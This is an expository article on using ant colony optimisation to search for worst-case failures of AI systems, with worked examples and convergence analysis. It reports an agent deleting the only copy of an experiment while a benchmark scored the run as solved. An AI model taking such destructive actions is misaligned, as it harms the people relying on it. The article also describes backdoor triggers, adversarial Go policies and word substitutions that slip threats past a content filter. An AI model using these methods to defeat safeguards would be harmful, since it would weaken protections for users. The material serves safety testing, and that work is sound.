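# Ant colony optimisation as a search for worst-case failures of AI systems

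## What makes an AI system's failure hard to find?

Ant colony optimisation (ACO) is a randomised search method in which many simulated ants build candidate solutions step by step. A numerical trace called pheromone makes the choices that went into good solutions more likely in the next round. In safety testing, the candidates are inputs or scenarios for an AI system, and a good candidate brings the system close to failing. Almost any testing method, from random sampling to trained adversaries, can find easy failures, so a more elaborate method is justified only if it helps find the hard ones. Failures can be hard to find for quite different reasons.

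### Average performance and the worst case

Evaluators usually test a trained system by running it on random inputs and reporting an average. This works well for quantities to which every run contributes, such as accuracy, but poorly for rare failures. If the system fails on a random input with probability p, then n independent runs all miss the failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Reducing that probability below 5% takes about 3/p runs.

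In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how often learned agents fell when they had to keep a simulated humanoid body upright. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, where an episode is one run from start to finish. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall therefore needs more than 300,000 random episodes, which is more than the agent's entire training used. A tester who stopped at 50,000 would probably see no falls.

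The gap between testing and use is even wider for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployment involves billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million queries has about a one in ten thousand chance of appearing in a thousand-query test, but at a billion queries a day it would appear about a hundred times daily.

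Averages also hide which inputs cause the failures. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares 34 models on RadSaFE-200, a set of clinical questions. On each of the fifteen worst questions, more than half of the models made high-risk errors.

A worst-case search picks inputs to make the system fail, using the results of earlier inputs to pick later ones. It is meant to establish whether a failing input exists and what it looks like, not how often users would run into it. Engineers who test aircraft and cars call this falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding a sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its specification.

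Good average performance is weak evidence about the worst case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. They are poor players that human amateurs can beat, but they defeat KataGo by steering it into positions where it blunders.

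Jones and colleagues raise fair objections to searching for the worst case. They point out that an optimiser can find instances too rare to matter in practice, and that it can miss a behaviour by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck short of the best solution. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, consider it unjustified to demand that a model work on inputs unlike anything in its training, so they search only within the training distribution, as Uesato and colleagues do. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which inputs count. Finding a failure also doesn't show how often it occurs, though knowing that it exists is useful if a single occurrence would be catastrophic.

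### The parts of a search

The tested system is whatever the search tries to break, such as a language model, a braking controller, or an agent together with its tools and a simulated environment. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box when its internals are unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A tester with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the results. Large neural networks are usually black boxes in this sense even when their weights are available, because formal proofs about a network's behaviour work mainly for small networks. Wang and colleagues had slightly more than black-box access, since they could run KataGo's network on any position, but they could not read its weights.

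A query is one run of the tested system on one candidate input. Queries are the natural unit for measuring search effort, since running the system usually takes far longer than choosing the next input. In the humanoid experiment, random testing took 77 hours on average to produce one fall, even in a simulator that needs fairly little compute. The same input can also give different results on different runs, because both models and environments involve chance.

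A failure score measures how close the tested system came to failing on a query, and the search tries to increase it. For collision avoidance, an obvious score is the miss distance with its sign reversed, so that a nearer miss scores higher. If engineers have written the requirement as a formula, they can compute its "robustness", the margin by which a run satisfies the formula. Suppose two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A run in which they pass far apart has a large positive robustness, a near miss has a small positive one, and a violation has a negative one. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes falsification as lowering robustness until it turns negative, which is equivalent to raising a failure score defined as robustness with its sign reversed.

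Language models have no miss distance, since an output either contains the dangerous instructions or does not. Jones and colleagues instead use the probability that a given query produces the behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. It varies continuously, and many queries that look harmless have a small but non-zero value. It is difficult to measure because a tester needs either the model's token probabilities, which requires more than pure black-box access, or to run the same input many times.

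Failures also tend to cluster in failure regions, which are sets of related inputs on which the system fails in the same way. For example, in a "cyclic" attack on the Go program KataGo, the program lets the adversary capture a large ring-shaped group of its stones. After KataGo's developer had trained it on examples of the attack, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against it. These won again, mostly with rings of a different size or with different stones inside them. The variants look much alike to a human player and are no harder to defend against, but KataGo's training had covered only part of the failure region.

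### Rare, deep, isolated and masked failures

A failure is rare when only a tiny share of runs produces it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens in constant time. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test instead, because the running time of that test can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs typically produce no failures, and directly measuring the failure rates of the original and fine-tuned models took a few hundred thousand runs. Here the failure is rare among repeated answers to one prompt, whereas in the humanoid case it is rare among starting positions.

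Random sampling takes a long time to find rare failures, but a search guided by information about where they are likely can be much faster. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor of failure on data from earlier, clumsier versions of the humanoid agent, then tested the starting positions it rated most dangerous. The median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. Vardhan and Sztipanovits report a similar drop for a learned braking controller, from an average of about 22,000 episodes per failure to 36.

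Other failures are deep, meaning they occur only after a long chain of the right steps, none of which looks important by itself. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was building a software project when the disk filled up. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Each step was reasonable on its own, and the benchmark's final check marked the run as solved. To provoke this failure, a tester has to combine the full disk, the valuable directory and the missing backup, then let the agent work long enough to reach them. Runs in that study averaged about 30 steps in software and computer-use tasks, and the longest reached 200.

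Short tests miss failures that appear only late in a conversation, however many tests are run. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) traced 16 conversations in which an agent with tools eventually did something unsafe. None had gone wrong in the first four turns, half had by turn 11, and the last did so at turn 19. Sixteen is a small sample, but their larger comparison supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe completions was 5% when they allowed one turn and 22% over full conversations.

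An isolated failure is hard to find because similar inputs give no sign of it. The standard example is a backdoor, a hidden phrase planted in the training data that switches a model into bad behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly until the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", after which it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The model reads that phrase as four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. Its ordinary behaviour offers no hint of the phrase, so a tester has to guess it from about 6 × 10^18 possible four-token sequences.

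Even access to the model's internals may not help much. Khilar cites a public contest in which methods that followed the model's gradients recovered triggers about as well as sampling sentences at random. Free generation is no better. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 free generations from a backdoored model was related to the hidden behaviour, and that text would not have activated it. The target is perhaps slightly larger than the token count suggests, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor and that the trigger's position in the prompt matters little. The failure region is still small, however, and the search objective is flat around it.

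Finally, a failure is masked when something else attracts the search more strongly. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo learned to trick it into passing too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. This adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training budget and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and repeated the same attack. This time the attack found the cyclic weakness, which was by far the more serious of the two because it could also be exploited when KataGo used deep look-ahead. While the easy trick worked, little pushed the search towards anything else. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general drawback of falsification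 methods, which tend to converge on a single failure.

The score that guides the search can hide a failure. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) discusses a model of an automatic transmission that must keep the car's speed below 120 and the engine's rotation below 4,780. The score, called robustness, is the smaller of the two margins. Because rotation runs in the thousands and speed in the tens, the speed margin is nearly always the smaller one, so the search concentrates on the speed limit and neglects the rotation limit. Putting both quantities on a common scale removes the problem, but someone has to notice it first.

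### An illustration: ten steps with ten options

These difficulties often occur together, but a made-up example helps distinguish them. Suppose an AI agent handles a company's email and files. A test scenario has 10 steps, and at each step the tester picks one of 10 options, such as a particular message arriving, a file being missing or a tool returning an error. That gives 10^10 scenarios. Exactly one of them makes the agent send confidential data to an outsider, and it does so every time it is run.

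If one of 10^10 possible scenarios triggers the failure, a tester who draws scenarios uniformly at random misses it n times in a row with probability (1 − 10^−10)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n = 10^10 × ln 20, so a 95% chance of finding the failure takes about 3 × 10^10 queries, or about 950 years at one query a second. A tester who never repeats a scenario needs 9.5 × 10^9 queries for the same chance, which takes about 300 years.

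Now the tester also has a failure score, which counts the right steps before the first wrong one. The tester starts with any scenario and varies step 1 until the score rises, which takes at most nine further queries, then does the same for each later step. The agent leaks the data within 91 queries. Adding the score did not change how rare or how deep the failure is.

Most real scores will lie between these extremes. If the score stays at zero until the first five steps are all correct, the search has to find one combination in 10^5 by chance, which takes about 3 × 10^5 queries for 95% confidence. It can then find the other five steps in at most 45 more queries. Each further step without a signal multiplies the number of queries needed for the chance search by ten. A score can also mislead the search. If it rises steadily towards a scenario in which the agent drafts a suspicious email but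 never sends it, a search that follows the score will end up there and miss the real failure.

If the score records only whether the system failed, every scenario but one gets the same value. A query that misses rules out one scenario and gives no reason to prefer any of the others. If the failing scenario is equally likely to be anywhere, no method can find it in fewer than about 5 × 10^9 queries on average. Uesato and colleagues made no comparison with classical rare-event methods for this reason, because those methods search for higher values of a continuous score and their score was binary.

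Information from outside the search can help a tester find rare failures. One failure predictor learned from weaker agents, which fail more often, on the assumption that the final agent fails in related ways. Wang and colleagues similarly started their adversary against early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win. This assumption does not always hold well. Vardhan and Sztipanovits built the same kind of predictor for their braking controller and found that its quality varied a great deal with the course of training. For a system that fails only some of the time, a tester can also repeat each scenario and use the share of failures as a graded score, though this takes many queries per scenario.

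An ant colony faces the same constraint, because pheromone can only record differences in score between scenarios the ants have tried. Does that record help a tester find failures that are rare, deep, isolated or masked, and if so, which?

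## How does an ant colony search a space of test scenarios?

An ant colony stores what it has learned in a table with one number for each choice an ant can make. In the email-agent example, a scenario has 10 steps with 10 options each, so the table has 100 numbers to guide a search through 10^10 scenarios. This can only work if a choice that helps in one scenario tends to help in others.

### One round of the search

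Each ant starts with an empty scenario and adds one option at a time until the scenario is complete. *Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006) describes this as a walk on a construction graph, whose paths correspond to candidate solutions. The tester then runs the system on the finished scenario, which uses one query, and computes the failure score. A search with ten ants and 100 rounds uses 1,000 queries.

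Once all the ants in a round have their scores, the program updates the table. It first lowers every entry by the same percentage (evaporation), then raises the entries for the choices that went into good scenarios (deposit). The next ants draw their choices from the new table, and the rounds continue until the tester finds a failure or runs out of queries.

Several rules for drawing a choice exist. Dorigo and Stützle (2019), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, give this one as the most widely used:

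p_ij = (τ_ij^α · η_ij^β) / Σ_l (τ_il^α · η_il^β)

Here p_ij is the probability that an ant at decision point i picks option j, and τ_ij is the pheromone on that option. The heuristic guidance η_ij is a number for how promising the option looks before anyone has tried it. The sum runs over all options l that the ant may take at point i, so the probabilities add up to 1. The exponents α and β control how much the pheromone and the guidance count, respectively. The ants follow only the tester's guesses if α is 0, and only the pheromone if β is 0.

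Most early work on ACO dealt with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The usual guidance is one divided by the distance to the next city, which takes almost no computation and usually favours sensible choices. A tester will seldom have guidance this good for an AI system.

The update rule is

τ_ij ← (1 − ρ) · τ_ij + Σ_k Δτ_ij^k

The evaporation rate ρ is the share of pheromone that disappears in each round. Δτ_ij^k is the pheromone that ant k deposits, which is zero if that ant did not choose option j at point i. The sum covers only the ants allowed to deposit pheromone, and versions of ACO differ mainly in which ants these are.

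The meaning of the symbol ρ varies between papers. In *Finding Safety Errors with ACO*, Alba and Chicano (2007) apply ant colonies to model checking, which explores the states a program can reach and looks for one that violates a requirement. They write the update as τ ← ρτ + Δτ. In their model-checking papers, ρ is thus the share of pheromone kept, even though they call it the evaporation rate, so a value of 0.8 corresponds to 0.2 in the formula above.

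The original algorithms minimise a quantity, such as the length L of a tour, and deposit pheromone in proportion to 1/L. A tester wants to maximise the failure score, and some scores are negative, so the tester has to convert the score into a deposit. For example, if a test measures the smallest distance d in metres between two cars, a deposit of 1/(1 + d) gives 0.02 for a 40-metre miss, 0.2 for 4 metres and 0.67 for half a metre.

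The deposit rule matters most when every ant in a round scores zero. If deposits are proportional to the score, no ant deposits anything. Evaporation then shrinks all pheromone entries by the same percentage, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so a colony that started with equal entries keeps sampling at random. If the rule always gives the round's best ant a fixed amount, it has to break the tie arbitrarily. Over many rounds, this concentrates the search on a scenario that is no better than the others, much as real ants offered two equally long bridges to food end up all using the same one. When a failure is isolated and nearby scenarios give no signal of it, this would be worse than random testing.

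### One decision worked by hand

For example, a step might have three options, A, B and C, each with pheromone 1. With no guidance and α = 1, each option has a probability of one third. In the first round, B appears in a good scenario and receives a deposit of 0.6, while A and C receive none. Evaporation at ρ = 0.2 reduces all three entries to 0.8, and the deposit raises B's to 1.4. The entries now total 3.0, so B's probability is 1.4/3.0, or 47%. If the same thing happens in a second round, B's entry becomes 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.6 = 1.72 and the others fall to 0.64, which raises B's probability to 57%.

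| Rounds in which B earned 0.6 | Pheromone on A and on C | Pheromone on B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.72 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2.79 | 93% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 2.98 | 99% |

The other parameters change the speed and sometimes the direction of this shift. With α = 2, the first deposit would raise B's chance to 60%, because the pheromone values are squared, giving 1.4² for B and 0.8² for each of the others. If the tester considers C twice as promising as the others and sets its η to 2, with β = 1, then C has a 42% chance after the first round and B only 37%. A smaller ρ makes pheromone fade more slowly. An entry that receives no deposits loses half its value in about three rounds at ρ = 0.2, but takes about 34 rounds at ρ = 0.02.

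The process reinforces itself, since a more probable option appears in more scenarios and so can earn more deposits. This happens even if B contributed nothing to the good score, because an ant's deposit goes to every choice in its scenario. In the email example, the score counts the right steps before the first wrong one. If an ant gets the first two steps right and the third wrong, its deposit also rewards the wrong third choice, which ended the count, and the seven later choices, which did not affect the score. This method assumes that good solutions consist of good components, as Socha and Blum explain in *Ant Colony Optimization*. Later rounds can correct a false reward if other ants get the same score with different choices, but only while those choices still have a reasonable probability.

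### Ant System, Ant Colony System and Max-Min Ant System

In Ant System, the first version of ACO, every ant deposits pheromone. Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni (1996), in *The Ant System*, let each ant add Q/L to every leg of its tour, where L is the length of the tour and Q is a constant. (Their ρ is also the share of pheromone kept.) Good tours receive more pheromone than bad ones, but the difference can be small. If ten ants have scores ranging from 0.90 to 1.00 and deposit in proportion, the best ant deposits only 11% more than the worst.

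Dorigo and Gambardella (1997), in *Ant Colony System*, report that Ant System found good tours for up to about 30 cities but took too long on larger problems. Their version, Ant Colony System, is much greedier. With probability q0, set to 0.9, an ant takes the option with the highest product of pheromone and guidance. Otherwise it draws from the usual choice rule. In the worked example, B's probability after one deposit would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.47, or about 95%. At the end of a round, only the ant with the best tour since the search began deposits pheromone, and pheromone on choices outside that tour does not evaporate.

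Such a greedy rule would make most ants build nearly the same tour, so Ant Colony System also includes a local update. Each time an ant makes a choice, the program moves the entry for that choice a tenth of the way back to its starting value, which makes the next ant slightly less likely to repeat it. On one of Dorigo and Gambardella's benchmark problems, the average tour length was 14,625 with the local update and 15,308 without it. The local update is also useful in testing, because repeating a scenario yields no new information if the tested system always responds to it in the same way.

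Max-Min Ant System also lets only one ant deposit per round, but it directly limits how far the table's entries can differ. Stützle and Hoos (2000), in *MAX–MIN Ant System*, set a floor τ_min and a ceiling τ_max on the trails. After each update, the program moves any entry outside these limits to the nearer limit. (They, too, write ρ for the share kept.) Under the update rule, an entry that earns the same deposit in every round approaches that deposit divided by the evaporation rate, and this value is the ceiling. In the worked example, it is 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the tester adds a floor of 0.1, B's probability can never exceed 3/3.2, or 94%, and A and C each keep at least 3%.

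Stützle and Hoos also start all entries at the ceiling, so the ants try more alternatives before the pheromone strongly favours one. If A, B and C start at 3, B stays at 3 after its first deposit while the others drop to 2.4. B's probability is then 38% after one round and 44% after two, compared with 47% and 57% before.

To choose the floor, the tester decides how often a converged colony should rebuild its best scenario. Stützle and Hoos call a colony converged when, at every decision point, one option is at the ceiling and all others are at the floor. If an ant takes the ceiling option with probability p at each of n steps, it rebuilds the whole scenario with probability p^n. If the tester wants that probability to be 5% for the email agent, which has ten steps, p is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74. With ten options per step, p also equals τ_max/(τ_max + 9τ_min), so the floor has to be about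 1/26 of the ceiling.

At this setting, an ant departs from the best scenario found so far at 2.6 of its 10 steps on average. It has about a 0.2% chance of building any particular scenario that differs from the best one in a single step, and each further difference makes a scenario 26 times less likely. The limits keep every scenario possible, which matters for the convergence proofs, but the search still concentrates heavily on scenarios close to the best one.

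This concentration helps only if good solutions tend to resemble the best one. Stützle and Hoos tested this on six travelling salesman problems. For each, they collected 2,500 tours that small rearrangements could not improve, then correlated each tour's length with the number of legs in which it differed from the nearest optimal tour. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.63, so shorter tours tended to be closer to an optimum. On two randomly generated problems of assigning facilities to locations, the correlation was only about 0.02, and they expect ACO to do rather poorly on such problems. A tester cannot measure this correlation before finding a failure. For an isolated failure it would be close to zero, and for a masked one the best early scenarios could lead the search away from the failure.

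The tester also has to choose which single ant deposits pheromone. Under a best-so-far update, the ant with the best scenario since the start deposits in every round until another ant beats it. Under an iteration-best update, the ant with the best scenario of the current round deposits, even if earlier ants did better. Stützle and Hoos warn that a search with only best-so-far updates can settle too quickly around a poor solution. Iteration-best updates reward a wider range of choices because the best scenario varies more from round to round. On some of their larger problems, the best strategy was to use best-so-far updates increasingly often as the search went on. Dorigo and Gambardella found almost no difference between the two rules in Ant Colony System, with a slight advantage for best-so-far.

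Best-so-far updates also call for caution when the tested system behaves randomly, as many AI systems do, because a harmless scenario may get a high score by luck. That scenario can then receive deposits for the rest of the search, whereas under an iteration-best update the lucky run would receive only one. A tester who prefers best-so-far updates could rerun the best scenario every few rounds and replace its score with the average across its runs, which takes one extra query each time.

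Dorigo and Stützle write that for many problems ACO performs best when combined with local search, an optional step that improves the ants' solutions by small changes before the ants deposit pheromone. Trying a small change to a tour takes only a little arithmetic, but trying one to a test scenario takes a new query. Each scenario for the email agent has 90 neighbours that differ in one step, so checking all of them takes as many queries as nine rounds with ten ants. Results from route planning with local search are therefore weak evidence of how ACO would perform with few queries.

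### Ordered events as a construction graph

The classic papers on ACO deal with routes, schedules and assignments, so a tester of AI systems has to adapt an encoding from a similar problem. For the email agent, the closest template is a scheduling problem in which an ant decides which job a machine should process first, second and so on. Each node is an event at a particular step, such as "step 3: the file server returns an error", and edges lead from every event at one step to every event at the next. The simplest version attaches pheromone to the nodes, so each of the 100 entries measures how well an event has worked at a certain step.

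The travelling salesman problem suggests a different table, in which pheromone measures how well one event has worked directly after another. Dorigo and Stützle explain that moving the last city of a round trip to the front of the list leaves the trip unchanged, but moving the last job of a schedule to the front can completely change how good the schedule is. Pheromone is therefore better recorded by position for schedules and by succession for round trips. Either table could suit a search for AI failures, because a failure that appears only late in a conversation depends on position, while one that requires a full disk just before a clean-up request depends on succession. Dorigo and Stützle cite evidence that the search can get worse over time if the table is unsuitable.

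Position entries also cannot record that two events work only together. For example, the agent may come close to leaking data when a password reset at step 2 precedes a missing file at step 3, or when a calendar invitation at step 2 precedes a tool error at step 3. The deposits raise the entries for all four events. If the four entries are equally high, half of the ants that use these events will combine the password reset with the tool error, or the invitation with the missing file, and neither pair has any effect. The tester can avoid this by attaching pheromone to each pair of events at neighbouring steps, but the table then has 910 entries instead of 100. Each scenario still updates only 10 of them, so each entry receives deposits much less often.

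Incident reports could provide guidance for such a scenario. If tool errors have preceded most known leaks, the tester might set η to 3 for tool errors and to 1 for everything else. Guidance can also depend on the scenario built so far, for example by favouring a clean-up request once the disk is full. Dorigo and Stützle report that this kind of adaptive guidance was crucial for high performance in a scheduling problem and in one that involves choosing a collection of sets with low total weight. It takes more computation because the program must recalculate η at every step, but in AI testing the queries will usually take far more.

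Alba and Chicano derive their guidance from the requirement under test, using rules from earlier work on model checking. Each rule estimates how many program steps separate the current state from a violation. For example, if the error requires a full message queue, the estimate is the number of free places in the queue. If the error requires two conditions at once, the estimate is the sum of the two separate estimates, and if either condition is enough, it is the smaller of the two. The method works because their ants can inspect the program's state after every step. A tester could do something similar for an AI agent by running the scenario while an ant builds it and inspecting the simulated files and messages, even if the model is a black box.

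Some sequences of events make no sense. A colleague cannot reply to a message that nobody has sent, and the agent cannot open a file after its deletion. The program excludes such events before an ant chooses, just as Ant System uses a list of visited cities to stop an ant from visiting a city twice. An ant may still reach a dead end, where no permitted event remains. According to Dorigo and Stützle, the program can then abandon the walk, or let the ant complete an invalid solution and penalise that solution according to how badly it breaks the rules. Abandoning the walk uses fewer resources in testing, because the tester has not yet run a query on it. For heavily constrained problems, the program can also look ahead and exclude choices that would lead to a dead end.

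### Word substitutions in a text

A different kind of test checks whether small changes in wording make a model misjudge a text, for instance whether a content filter lets a threatening message through after a few words have changed. Suppose eight words in the message can be replaced, each with one of four synonyms. At each word an ant either keeps the original or picks a synonym, which gives 5^8, or about 390,000, possible texts. Each node pairs a word with one of its five options, and each pair has its own pheromone value, so the table has 40 entries. This follows the method for assigning facilities to locations, where pheromone measures how well facility i has worked at location j. Pheromone for the order in which the ant visits the words would be useless, because that order doesn't affect the finished text. The failure score could be the drop in the filter's confidence that the message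 is a threat.

The guidance η could be the similarity in meaning between a synonym and the original word, which would keep the texts natural but would not steer the search towards failures. To estimate which words affect the filter's score, the tester could delete each word in turn and record the change. This takes eight queries, and the program can then raise η for all synonyms of the influential words.

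Changing too many words would produce a different message, so the tester might allow at most three changes. An ant that has made three changes must keep every remaining word. This leaves 4,065 valid texts, few enough to test them all. But with 30 replaceable words and exactly six changes, there are 2.4 billion.

If the ants go through the words from left to right, the limit on changes means that the search would hardly test the end of the message. At first all five options are equally likely, so an ant changes the first word with a probability of 80%. It can change the eighth word only if it has made at most two changes in the previous seven, so it does so in fewer than 0.4% of texts. This bias comes from the encoding, not the filter. Dorigo and Stützle describe a related finding by Merkle and Middendorf, who showed for idealised ordering problems that restrictions on valid choices can bias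 the ants' decisions. The tester can avoid the bias by having each ant visit the words in a random order, since the pheromone is tied to the words regardless of when the ant visits them.

Some conditions apply only to the whole text. For example, three replacements may each be acceptable but together turn a threat into nonsense, and letting nonsense through is not a failure of the filter. The program has to check these conditions after the ant has finished the text and before the tester queries the filter. Without this check, nonsense texts may get the highest scores and attract more and more ants.

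### Settings of a simulator

Tests of a braking controller usually vary the settings of a simulated situation, such as the car's speed, its distance from an obstacle, the friction of the road and the weather. The simplest encoding divides each setting into a limited number of values. Each node is one setting at one value, such as a distance of 30 metres, and has its own pheromone level. Five settings with 30 values each give 24.3 million situations but only 150 pheromone entries.

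If the ant chooses the speed first, η for each distance can be the speed divided by the distance, which is large when the car would reach the obstacle soon. At 20 metres per second, η is 0.5 for a distance of 40 metres and 0.67 for 30 metres.

This guidance is highest for distances too short for any controller to stop the car. A car that can slow down by at most 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop from that speed. If the obstacle is closer, even a perfect controller will hit it, so the crash does not count as a controller failure. The program therefore has to calculate the stopping distance for the chosen speed and friction and remove all shorter distances from the ant's options.

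Dividing settings into separate values has two drawbacks. A search that tries only whole metres will miss a failure that occurs only between 30.3 and 30.6 metres. The table also treats 30 and 31 metres as unrelated options, so deposits on one don't make the other more likely to be chosen, although the car will usually behave similarly at both. Halving the spacing for all five settings helps with the first problem but multiplies the number of situations by 32.

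### Continuous settings

Socha and Dorigo (2008) extended ACO to settings that can take any value in a range. Their version replaces the pheromone table with an archive of good solutions, and new solutions come from random draws around the stored ones. Socha and Blum describe the procedure in detail. The program first fills the archive with k random solutions and ranks them by quality, with the best at rank 1. An ant then picks one stored solution, with a probability proportional to a weight that falls with the rank r:

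ω_r ∝ exp(−(r − 1)² / (2q²k²))

A smaller value of the parameter q makes the ants favour the best solutions more strongly. For each setting, the ant then draws a new value from a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on the value in the chosen solution. The width of this distribution is the average distance between that value and the values in the other stored solutions, multiplied by a constant. Over many ants, this amounts to sampling from a weighted mixture of normal distributions. After each round, the program adds the new solutions to the archive and keeps only the best k.

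Suppose the archive holds four distances from the obstacle, 26, 28, 32 and 38 metres, in order of decreasing failure score. With q = 0.5, an ant picks them with probabilities of 36%, 31%, 22% and 12%. If it picks 26 metres, the other three distances are 2, 6 and 12 metres away, or 6.7 on average, and multiplying by a constant of 0.8 gives a standard deviation of 5.3 metres. The ant then draws a new distance, usually within about 5 metres of 26. The draws narrow as the stored distances move closer together. A larger constant slows this narrowing, and Socha and Blum compare its role to that of the evaporation rate.

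Some draws fall outside the permitted range. In this example, about 43% would be below the stopping distance of 25 metres. *Random-Key Optimizer and Linearization for the Quadratic Multiple Constraints Variable-Sized Bin Packing* (2025), a paper on packing items into bins, uses rejection sampling for values between 0 and 1, which means drawing again until the value is valid. Socha and Blum also mention repairing or penalising invalid solutions. Redrawing suits a tester well because rejected values use no queries.

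The archive has an advantage over a table with separate entries for each setting, because an ant bases all its settings on the same stored solution and so starts from a combination that has already worked. If the controller comes close to failing at high speed on a dry road and at low speed on ice, the archive can hold both situations, but separate entries for speed and friction would also lead ants to high speed on ice. Socha and Blum also let each ant rotate its coordinate system towards another stored solution, so that it can change related settings together.

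The search can be greedy. In one experiment, Socha and Blum stored 148 solutions and set q to 0.01, so ants pick one of the four best solutions about 99% of the time. The other 144 matter mainly because they help determine the width of the draws. Socha and Blum used the method to train small neural networks for medical diagnosis, which is a different task from finding failures. On the breast cancer data, the method did not differ significantly from random sampling, and they concluded that this problem was easy, with many reasonably good solutions scattered across the search space. The method clearly did better than random sampling on the diabetes and heart disease data.

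Most simulators mix different types of settings. Distance is continuous, the number of pedestrians is a whole number, and the weather is a category with no natural order. In *Ant Colony Optimization for Mixed-Variable Optimization Problems*, Liao, Socha and colleagues have the user declare the type of each variable. Their algorithm treats ordered values, such as the number of pedestrians, as if they were continuous. It has a separate mechanism for categories, so "fog" does not have to lie between "rain" and "snow".

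## What do the convergence proofs guarantee?

Trail limits keep every scenario possible, however strongly the pheromone favours one of them. Mathematicians have used properties of this kind to prove that a colony finds an optimal solution if it runs for long enough. For a tester, the optimal solution is the scenario with the highest failure score. If the system can fail, and the score ranks every failure above every harmless run, that scenario is a failure. However, random sampling has the same guarantee, and often a stronger one.

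### Convergence in value and in solution

A search converges in value if the probability that it has tried an optimal solution approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. It converges in solution if the ants also end up building only optimal solutions. Gutjahr calls these best-so-far convergence and model convergence in *Convergence Analysis of Metaheuristics*. The model is whatever the search uses to generate new candidates, which in an ant colony is the pheromone table.

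Random sampling converges in value, because the chance that every query misses approaches zero as long as failures have any probability. But finding the email agent's single failing scenario takes 10^10 queries on average. Gutjahr considers convergence in value too generous a criterion because even very inefficient searches meet it, and he attaches more importance to convergence in solution. If the ants build better and better scenarios, the colony must be using the results of earlier rounds, so there is more reason to expect it to beat random sampling.

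Gutjahr also considers a program that samples at random until it finds the optimum and then repeats that solution for ever. It would converge in solution without learning. He rules this out because the program cannot detect when it has reached the optimum. This is true of the travelling salesman problem, where a shorter tour may always exist, but often not of testing. A tester who sees the agent send confidential data to an outsider knows that the search has succeeded and can stop it. Convergence in solution is therefore weaker evidence of an efficient search in testing than in route planning.

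A tester also has less use for convergence in solution. One failing run is enough to show that a failure exists, and a colony that keeps rebuilding the same scenario uses up queries that could go towards finding other failures. Convergence in value matters here, and some ant colony algorithms lack it.

### How a colony can lose the right choice for ever

Gutjahr obtained the first convergence results for the graph-based ant system, a simplified colony with no minimum pheromone level. *Convergence and Running Time of Time-dependent Ant Colony Algorithms* (Manthey, van Rhijn and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which all pheromone entries start equal and add up to 1. After each round, the algorithm reduces every entry by a fraction ρ, then adds a total of ρ, split equally among the choices in the best solution so far, which keeps the sum at 1. The ants choose by pheromone alone, without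 heuristic guidance.

For the email agent, each of the 100 entries starts at 0.01, and each of the ten options at a step has a 10% chance. An option that no ant picks receives no deposit, so its chance falls to 0.1 × (1 − ρ)^m after m rounds. With ρ = 0.2, these chances add up to only 0.5 over infinitely many rounds. If one ant walks per round, there is about a 60% probability that it never picks a particular option, which is the product of 1 − 0.1 × 0.8^m over all rounds. Using ten ants per round would reduce this to 0.6%, as would using a single ant with ρ = 0.02.

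To find the failure, an ant must make ten right choices in the same walk, which is much harder. Suppose the failure is isolated, so that every other scenario scores zero, and the colony keeps reinforcing the first scenario it tried. If that scenario shares no step with the failing one, a colony sending out ten ants per round has a total chance of about 1.1 × 10^−9 of ever finding the failure. Nine tenths of that chance comes from the first round, before any pheromone has evaporated.

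The same calculation works for any search. Let r(k) be the probability that round k finds an optimal solution, given that no earlier round has. The probability of never finding one is the product of 1 − r(k) over all rounds. If no r(k) equals 1, this product is zero exactly when the r(k) add up to infinity. Under uniform sampling, r(k) is constant, so the sum is infinite. In the isolated example with constant evaporation, r(k) shrinks by the same factor every round, so the sum is finite.

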